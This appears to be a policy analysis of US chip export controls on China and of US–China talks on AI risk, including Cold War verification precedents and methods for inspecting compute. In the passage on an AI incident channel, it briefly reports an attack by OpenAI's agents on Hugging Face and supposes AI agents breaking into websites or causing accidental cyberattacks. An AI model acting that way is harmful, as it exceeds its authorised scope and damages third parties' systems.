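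BIS now says that the 2023 rule always covered chips for a data centre whose main user is a Chinese company, which may be its most contentious claim. It advises anyone who broke that rule to report themselves. Yet the former Biden official Chris McGuire had said publicly that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way was legal. WilmerHale adds that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the authority. BIS has partly avoided this problem by regulating what happens to the chips, which it clearly has the authority to control, but a court could still find that it is really regulating a service.

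This rule was a win for the denial camp. Within a year of the H200 decision, which approved 879,000 chips for China itself, the government required a licence to rent Chinese companies the equivalent of 760 chips. The rule also gave supporters of diffusion something they wanted by formally repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

### Three bills in the defence package

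Congress may now make some of this harder to reverse. Eastland reported for Bloomberg that by 4 December 2026 the leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last to agree. Neither chamber had passed the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

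The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. It began as Mast's bill to give Congress a say over chip exports, and his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026), would have required BIS to refuse every licence for the most powerful chips and to send Congress any proposed licence for weaker ones, including the H200, 30 days in advance. Congress could then have stopped the sale by passing a joint resolution, though the president could have vetoed it.

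The June version would also have cancelled existing licences, including those for H200s. It defined the chips it covered partly by memory speed, with a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second, so it would have covered the H20 too. It would have blocked new sales until the government delivered an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" for winning "the artificial intelligence race". In that strategy, the government would have had to determine whether China would cut back its own chip programme if it could buy American chips. Denial and diffusion hawks have disagreed about this since 2025, so it was odd to propose a ban before answering the question.

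The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require one type of foreign customer, specialist cloud companies, to install software that can track the chips.

The Match Act would control sales of chipmaking tools to China. In 2024 Chinese chipmakers legally bought $38 billion worth of these tools from the five leading suppliers, 66% more than in 2022, according to a House select committee investigation described in Reuters' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* (2025). Because American, Dutch and Japanese rules differed, foreign suppliers could sell to some Chinese companies that American suppliers could not. Under the bill, American officials would first negotiate with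 allies and then impose controls on foreign suppliers directly. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing some machines already in China, but the current version would let them apply for permission to do so.

The Banks–Warren bill, which was dropped from the previous year's version of this annual package, would only have given American customers first choice of the chips. The new measures are a much larger victory for those who want to deny China the chips, although Trump still has to sign them. He has repeatedly said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so he has little reason to veto the package over the provision that covers them.

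## Whether the export controls have worked

Congress is preparing to tighten the chip controls while experts still disagree about whether they work. Part of the disagreement is over what the controls are supposed to achieve. Supporters have hoped for at least five results, and judging any of them requires guessing what would have happened if China had been free to buy the chips.

- Less compute in China. The country's total is growing, so the question is how many more chips Chinese companies would have bought, which depends on how much money they could have raised.
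- A wider gap between American and Chinese models. A small gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, because without them it might have been smaller still.
- Slower Chinese chipmaking. Without controls, Chinese factories would have had better machines, but Chinese companies would have had less reason to buy those factories' chips.
- Less military use. This requires a guess about what the Chinese armed forces would have done with better chips.
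- More time for safety. A longer lead helps only if American laboratories are more careful than they would have been with a shorter one.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* offers one of the few explicit guesses, tentatively estimating that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks the controls make a much bigger difference. He told the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that without them, China would put huge state subsidies into AI and build some of the world's largest data centres.

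### How much compute China has

Nobody outside China can count its chips directly, so analysts estimate how many it has obtained through each channel and add them up. They express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second. In April 2026 Aqib Zakaria published such an estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, using company filings, production estimates and press reports.

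| Where the compute comes from | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

His colleague Nick Corvino reached the same total by estimating how much computing China's chatbots, surveillance systems and training runs need. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his total depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. According to ChinaTalk, Corvino estimated a need for about 558,000 H100-equivalents and then assumed that 20% of the country's chips were working at any moment. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would give a total of 1.9 to 5.6 million.

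A reader of Zakaria's article cited a Chinese government speech that puts the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria's table gives for chips inside China.

By October the Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million and forecast 8.8 million for 2027, with about 65% of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the institute estimated that remote access supplied 24% of China's compute and smuggling about 22%. It used the estimates to argue for tighter controls.

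In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at about a fifth, down from over a third in Zakaria's count, at least partly because the method changed. Rented chips matter more for frontier training because they sit in the kind of large clusters it needs. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute Chinese laboratories can use for it.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 could therefore be important. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. If the rule stopped half, the delay would be over five months. But it might stop much less, because it exempts recommendation systems. McGuire warned that a broad reading of this exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".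 The company that runs the two largest rental sites in Malaysia gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, which both recommends videos and trains frontier models on rented chips. Officials would have to find out which chips ByteDance uses for each purpose.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Researchers at CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. Using these listings and press reports, they estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

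Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the count to the end of 2025 using two methods. On the export side, the researchers added up alleged cases from indictments and journalism, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of it. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the amount each was likely to sell. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, and Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

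Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total, and neither has been proven in court. In the first, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-based servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The second involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company linked to Jensen Huang's resignation. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that 50,000 processors went to China. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

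A single new case can change these estimates a great deal. When the Supermicro allegations became public, Zakaria raised his figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

The scale of smuggling shows that enforcement has been weak, but also that the controls constrain Chinese buyers. Smuggled servers can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could order from Nvidia.

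The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 to check where chips ended up, and only one of them covered South-East Asia. That December, an officer visited a warehouse in the region to inspect a company's servers. The machines there were dummies with stickers peeled from the real servers, according to an indictment, apparently in the Supermicro case. Mint reports that the number of officers should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

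Pressure on other governments may achieve more than inspections. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. After Washington threatened to restrict its supply, Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of the trade may have moved to other routes. The new limits on renting chips could also increase smuggling, since operators in the region who have lost their Chinese customers may be tempted to ship chips to them instead.

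### Huawei, SMIC and the memory shortage

US officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 AI chips that year. It shipped 812,000, according to figures from the Chinese site Guancha cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled parts it could not get made in China. Engineers who took apart its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. The officials may have been roughly right about what Chinese factories could make, but they badly underestimated how many chips Huawei could supply.

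Memory is now the main limit on China's production of AI chips. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed beside the processor so that data moves quickly between them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which half will use slower memory, about 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year.

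The 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. McGuire also estimates 4%. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that the share will fall from 2025 to 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's production at only 1–2% of American production in 2026, a figure that David Feith, a China hawk, has cited in testimony.

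SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic estimate for SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors. By that estimate, SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month on its advanced lines in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it made nothing else. This may be consistent with the lower estimates, because processors need fast memory for most AI work, and most of the fast memory CXMT makes is unusable.

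Without EUV machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC. A single defect can ruin a processor, so larger ones fail more often. Huawei has reduced each of the two processors in its latest chip from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, which Epoch attributes to this higher failure rate. The chip has roughly half the computing power of the H100, which was released in 2022.

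Huawei says it is closing the gap with Nvidia, and in September 2026 it announced that its next training chip would arrive in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's in operations per second until at least 2030. But for tasks limited by memory speed, Huawei's best chip may perform about as well per dollar as Nvidia's, although Nvidia would still benefit from its better software.

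The restrictions on chipmaking tools and memory have probably slowed Chinese chipmaking more clearly than the chip bans have slowed Chinese AI. A Chinese company that can't buy an H100 can rent one in Malaysia, but SMIC has no similar way to get access to an EUV machine.

### Distillation and the small gap between models

America's lead over China is much larger in chips than in models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The most popular explanation for the difference is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves the developer from paying specialists to write problems and solutions.

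Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI offers its customers tools for it. The American complaint is about copying without permission. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. That figure comes from a competitor and doesn't show how many of the messages were used for training. The Chinese government rejects the American accusations, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that copying explains their progress.

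The Institute for Progress calculates that distillation halves the 13-month gap that compute alone would produce, the same effect as quadrupling China's chips. On that estimate, each doubling of chips is worth a little over three months. The 60% extra cost of compute would then set Chinese laboratories back by only about two months, assuming they would have spent the same amount anyway. If state subsidies would have given them four times as many chips without the controls, as McGuire's argument might suggest, the controls have set them back by six and a half months.

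Distillation is probably one reason the gap is small, but the institute's estimate implies that it explains the whole difference, because the observed gap is already about six and a half months. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, describes another cause, which is that restrictions pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. Uncounted chips could also matter. If Chinese laboratories had twice as much compute as analysts think, that would account for three of the missing months. Distillation also cannot fully replace chips, since a company still needs plenty of them to serve a copied model to millions of users.

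### What Chinese developers report

Chinese companies' accounts are some of the best evidence that the shortage is real. In late November 2026, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new restrictions, "It sets everyone back in China." The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move half of that to Chinese suppliers, who can't keep up with demand. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target for data-centre capacity, according to Mint's *China's AI race*.

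Executives can blame American rules for delays that have other causes. Z.ai's delay came suspiciously fast, because data centres already serving Chinese customers have until February to obtain licences. But a start-up that needs investors has good reason to play down a shortage. Some data-centre operators also seem to have reacted before they had to. A day after the rule took effect, a company that provides infrastructure for Alibaba gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal in Malaysia.

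The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that the gap between American and Chinese models could widen to nine months. But American companies have also been making their models harder to distil. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such measures. If the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rule contributed.

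### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers on American technology. This was partly true while the sales lasted. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20 chips before the United States blocked the sales in April 2025, and Nvidia still had 55% of the Chinese market that year.

The H200 was a better test, and the result counted against Nvidia's argument, since Beijing passed up most of the chips it could have bought. According to the Institute for Progress (2026), the January rule could have allowed exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make itself in 2026. That ratio depends on the institute's low estimate of Chinese production. On Epoch's figures, a million H200s would have provided only slightly more computing power than Huawei's output for the year, but adding them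 would still have roughly doubled the total.

Orders were weak because American and Chinese rules conflicted, not because demand was weak. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* explains that Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told its companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Buyers could not easily comply with both. Chinese companies would gladly depend on Nvidia if their government let them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, but American officials returned the applications without a decision. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for gaming and design, to run AI.

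According to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push*, Phelix Lee, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, thinks Huang's case for the sales alerted Beijing to the danger of relying on his chips. Huang had promised Washington that the chips would keep China dependent, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to refuse them. Part of China's shortage since early 2026 has therefore been Beijing's choice, a fact that both critics and supporters of the controls tend to leave out when they blame or credit Washington.

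Alvin Graylin and his co-author Rosenwasser argue that the controls can't stop AI from spreading and only speed up China's search for substitutes. Market figures support their claim about substitutes. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90% of domestic sales of high-end AI chips in 2026, twice their share in 2025, and to ship at least 83% more of them. But Chinese makers sold about 1.6 million of the 4 million AI chips that Chinese buyers bought in 2025. An 83% increase would bring them to about 3 million, enough to replace much, but not all, of what foreign suppliers used to sell.

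It is less clear whether China would have pushed so hard for self-reliance in semiconductors without the controls. Amodei and Anthropic say it would have. An article in American Affairs argues that China did not always pursue self-reliance, since Chinese companies had long worked within global supply chains. Both accounts can be partly right. The Chinese government had funded its chipmakers for years but still had trouble making its technology companies buy from them, and Washington solved that problem by cutting off the alternative. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) points out that the money and chips China spends on building resilience to sanctions are not available for building better models now.

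Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the remote-access rule will make a big difference even if officials enforce it only half-heartedly. McGuire thinks it possible that by 2027 or 2028 China won't have enough compute at home for a frontier training run of reasonable length. That seems doubtful given the Institute for Progress's forecast that China will have about 6 million H100-equivalents in 2027 even if it can't rent any. But those chips would be spread across many companies and uses, so a single laboratory might still run short.

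The evidence better supports Miller and McGuire's claim that the controls slow China down than the claim that they achieve nothing, if that is what Graylin and Rosenwasser mean. But it supports only a delay. Substitutes will improve, so a policy that delays China by several months in 2027 may delay it by less in 2032.

### Military use

The controls are officially meant to keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. Bloomberg reviewed procurement records and found at least seven universities with military ties looking for access to Nvidia H200s (The Straits Times, *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*). Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to a group known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence". Several blacklisted institutions say on their websites that they already use older Nvidia chips.

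The quantities seem small, and Bloomberg found no proof that any of the universities had obtained H200s or broken American rules. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists purchases of restricted hardware by universities across China, but some of the links to the military are weak. Peking University, for example, has "indirect ties" to the defence industry and bought networking equipment for a medical AI system.

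Nvidia told Bloomberg that China had plenty of its own chips for military purposes, and dismissed the idea that its armed forces would depend on a small number of used ones. The company has an interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable. Running a targeting system takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model, and Beijing can give the military priority. The controls have probably not kept the military from using AI. They may have limited the quality of that AI by slowing the development of civilian models it could adopt, but no public evidence shows this.

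### Time for safety and the price in cooperation

80,000 Hours calls the export controls one of the few measures that have given the United States more time. There is no clear example of anyone using that time to work on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026 because of their own models' behaviour, and neither needed a lead over China to do so.

The controls may even help American companies to develop AI faster. Amazon has said it won't have enough computing power to meet demand in 2026 or 2027, so American companies soon buy the chips that can't go to China. Data-centre operators in South-East Asia that are losing Chinese customers are now seeking American ones. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that rents chips to ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by mid-2027. Unless a rule or agreement makes laboratories use a lead for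 safety, competition will probably lead them to use the extra compute to build stronger models.

Sebastian Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but now thinks they may have discouraged China from cooperating on AI safety. In his view, the United States had to choose between treating China as the main danger and recruiting it to help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and rogue states. It could hardly expect that help while trying to deprive China of chips. On a visit to China, he found academics and laboratory heads debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions, and he came away thinking that Washington had been wrong to assume it could not talk to China about safety.

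McGuire replies that Biden's officials considered and rejected this option. They believed that Chinese leaders saw arms control as a trick that had helped the United States defeat the Soviet Union, and that Beijing would take American technology without cooperating in good faith. He still favours talks on narrow safety problems, where rivals have a common interest.

Neither can show what would have happened under a different policy in 2022. China's retaliation over rare earths shows that controls can damage relations, and they have very likely affected Beijing's trust. But they have not prevented all talks, since Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the remote-access rule took effect.

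## US–China agreements on AI risk

Chris McGuire claims that Chinese leaders see arms control as an American trick, which implies that Moscow lost from it. Many American hawks think Moscow gained from it by cheating. The history gives both views some support, but it also shows that governments that distrust each other can limit a shared danger when each can check on the other.

### Cold War agreements and how each side checked them

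During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took almost 12 hours to receive and decode an important message from Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct teletype link, known as the hotline. It limited no weapons and did not depend on either side's good intentions. During the Middle East war of 1967, US officials used it to explain that American planes were flying towards a damaged US ship, the Liberty, and were not joining the fighting.

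The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which the United States and the Soviet Union could each detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Both countries continued to test underground for more than 25 years.

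In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and limited missile defences. They counted launchers instead of warheads because satellites could see launchers, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 added inspections on the ground. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles in front of each other's inspectors, and each let the other keep a permanent team outside one of its missile plants.

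The Soviet Union violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. American satellites found it in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation six years later and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was a much worse case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

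A frontier data centre, like a large radar, is too big to hide. But the work inside it can be hard to identify, just as a laboratory that makes weapons can look like one that makes vaccines.

### What the two governments wrote down and what they only said

| Meeting | Subject | In writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | General talks on AI risk | Separate summaries, no joint commitment |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Yes, in both governments' summaries |
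| Beijing, May 2026 | A new AI dialogue | Announced by China, absent from the White House fact sheet |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Yes, in both governments' summaries |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | No |

According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the Geneva talks drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once had, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts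 that the channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

In Lima that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was not a treaty, and neither government made its restraint conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement commits them to little, but it is the clearest limit on AI that both governments have put in writing.

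After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The White House fact sheet on the summit covered aircraft, soybeans and beef but did not mention AI. The Chinese foreign ministry, however, announced that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry described a broader purpose than Bessent had, which was to promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

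The dialogue was first held in September, during trade talks in the United States. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported that Bessent would lead the dialogue, and that it would be the first official one on AI alone since Trump returned to office. China's commerce ministry later confirmed the session, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Xinhua, 2026) called the wider exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Neither description gives any results.

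A few days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' summaries, which are almost identical on these points, though only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". CBS News reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

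The two accounts differ more on the agenda. In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

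### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough for the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might have qualified under Triolo's standard, but probably not under Chan's.

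Each government also has to know about an incident before it can warn the other. Triolo says both would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the United States will have no such federal law unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act or a similar bill.

A warning may also come too late or be hard to believe. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident. The hotline had the same weakness, but in 1967 Moscow could watch where the American planes went. An AI agent's route through a network is harder to follow, so the sender would have to include technical evidence with the message. Companies and intelligence agencies may not want to share it.

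### Shenzhen

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the understanding in two ways, first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. A drone that picks its own target during a battle that a general ordered would break the first rule but not the second.

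The Chinese account of what Xi said is vaguer. According to the Chinese state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm a rule about military operations. The Chinese summary of the summit promised more cooperation on AI, and Washington had not yet published its own when Bloomberg reported on the summit in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

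Trump announced "joint guardrails" at the White House the same day as Bessent's interview, but did not say what they would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). When NBC asked him what the minimum safeguards would involve, he said that he and Xi had not got into definitions, according to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The article also describes a written declaration that the two leaders adopted with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that week. The declaration's listed subjects include strategic stability, oil products and reform of the United Nations, but not AI.

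It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. Both governments had scheduled another exchange for November, and observers expected it around the Shenzhen summit, but on 17 November it still had no date. Bessent travelled to Shenzhen and the presidents discussed AI, but there seems to have been no public report of a separate session by early December.

### What inspectors could verify

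A large training run leaves physical traces. Suppose an agreement required governments to declare any run of more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would apply. About 29,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take 100 days to complete a run of that size. With cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can find a building with the necessary power lines and cooling equipment, and inspectors could compare its electricity use with what the owner had declared.

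Inspectors can also check roughly where a chip is. A trusted computer sends it a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within a hundredth of a second proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. If the computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Beijing. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, because the network may be busy. The method works only for chips that support it, and China could leave it out of Huawei's chips.

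Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training. The developer would give a full account of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched. In principle, this could expose a false declaration without making the developer publish the model. The scheme would require new features in chips, access to data centres and confidence that no large cluster was missing from the list.

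Existing methods would miss many of the things that matter most:

- A better training method can cut the computing power a model needs. If the requirement halved every year, the run above would need only about 3,700 chips after three years.
- A finished model can cross a border on a portable drive.
- The same model can write business software or look for weaknesses in a power grid.
- A drone looks the same whether or not its software waits for human approval.

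The last item makes the Shenzhen understanding almost impossible to verify. Even a genuine rule might achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person would then be involved in every decision but rarely overrule the machine.

Released models are easier to examine, since American testers can download most Chinese ones. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face host foreign models only after the models pass American safety tests. The US could do this without China's permission. But he reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. That would make dangerous models harder to steal or misuse, but outsiders would lose the easiest way to check them.

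### The objection that Beijing would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg say that Beijing wants AI arms control because it "intends to cheat" and catch up while American companies obey the rules. They add that inspections can help a cheating country learn about the other side's systems while it hides its own. They consider China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization a way to spread technology to China and delay the leading country.

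They infer Beijing's intentions mainly from its record on trade agreements and give no direct evidence that it plans to break an AI treaty. Still, a careful negotiator would assume that China might cheat if it stood to gain. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a signature alone gives little assurance when nobody can inspect the laboratories.

Whether a government gains by cheating depends heavily on how long the cheating stays hidden. If the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma (4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual pacing, 2 for mutual racing) are yearly, and the agreement would otherwise last ten years, a government that honours the agreement gets 30 in total. A government that cheats from the start and hides it for n years gets 4 in each of those years and 2 in each remaining year, or 20 + 2n in total, so it gains only if the cheating stays hidden for more than five years.

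This calculation does not require trust, but two of its assumptions could be wrong. First, later punishment would not matter if a year of secret progress gave the cheater a decisive strategic advantage. Second, the other side might not respond when it discovers the cheating, just as the powers that watched Germany rearm did not. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project also depends on timely detection, so hawks who prefer deterrence to treaties still face the problem of verification.

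MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the cheating problem by proposing only that each government describe the risks it sees and the precautions it takes, without making its precautions conditional on the other's. If both governments would test whether models can help with biological weapons anyway, neither is worse off for testing when the other doesn't. Richard Nixon set a precedent when he ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. Soviet cheating was dangerous, but the convention had not made the United States give up a weapon it wanted to keep.

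This answers Dodge and Hochberg on sharing information about common dangers but not on slowing down, because a government that delays a powerful model does lose something if its rival continues. McGuire wants stricter chip controls but has also argued that talks should aim for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for now. Their approach is more likely than McGuire's to produce an agreement, though less likely to produce one that changes what the laboratories do.

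Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University also favours starting small. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, a regular technical working group and voluntary lists of cyberattacks that neither side should carry out. The Center for International Security and Strategy, where she is deputy director, warns that governments could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. She criticises Washington as well as Beijing, which she faults for not publishing a clear agenda of its own for the dialogue.

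### How race language affects people in China who want safety rules

Samm Sacks of New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one of the meetings said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

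An official who proposes delaying a Chinese model has to explain why China should wait while Washington says it intends to dominate. But the remark from Shanghai is one unnamed person's opinion, reported second-hand, and Chinese officials still talk about safety. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech in Shanghai to safety. Race language may discourage proposals to slow Chinese companies more than it discourages general calls for control.

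A more practical obstacle, according to Xiao, is that Chinese and American researchers have fewer opportunities to meet, and some worry that joining technical discussions could make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She asks both governments to speak less about rivalry and to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks.

### Chip rules and talks at the same time

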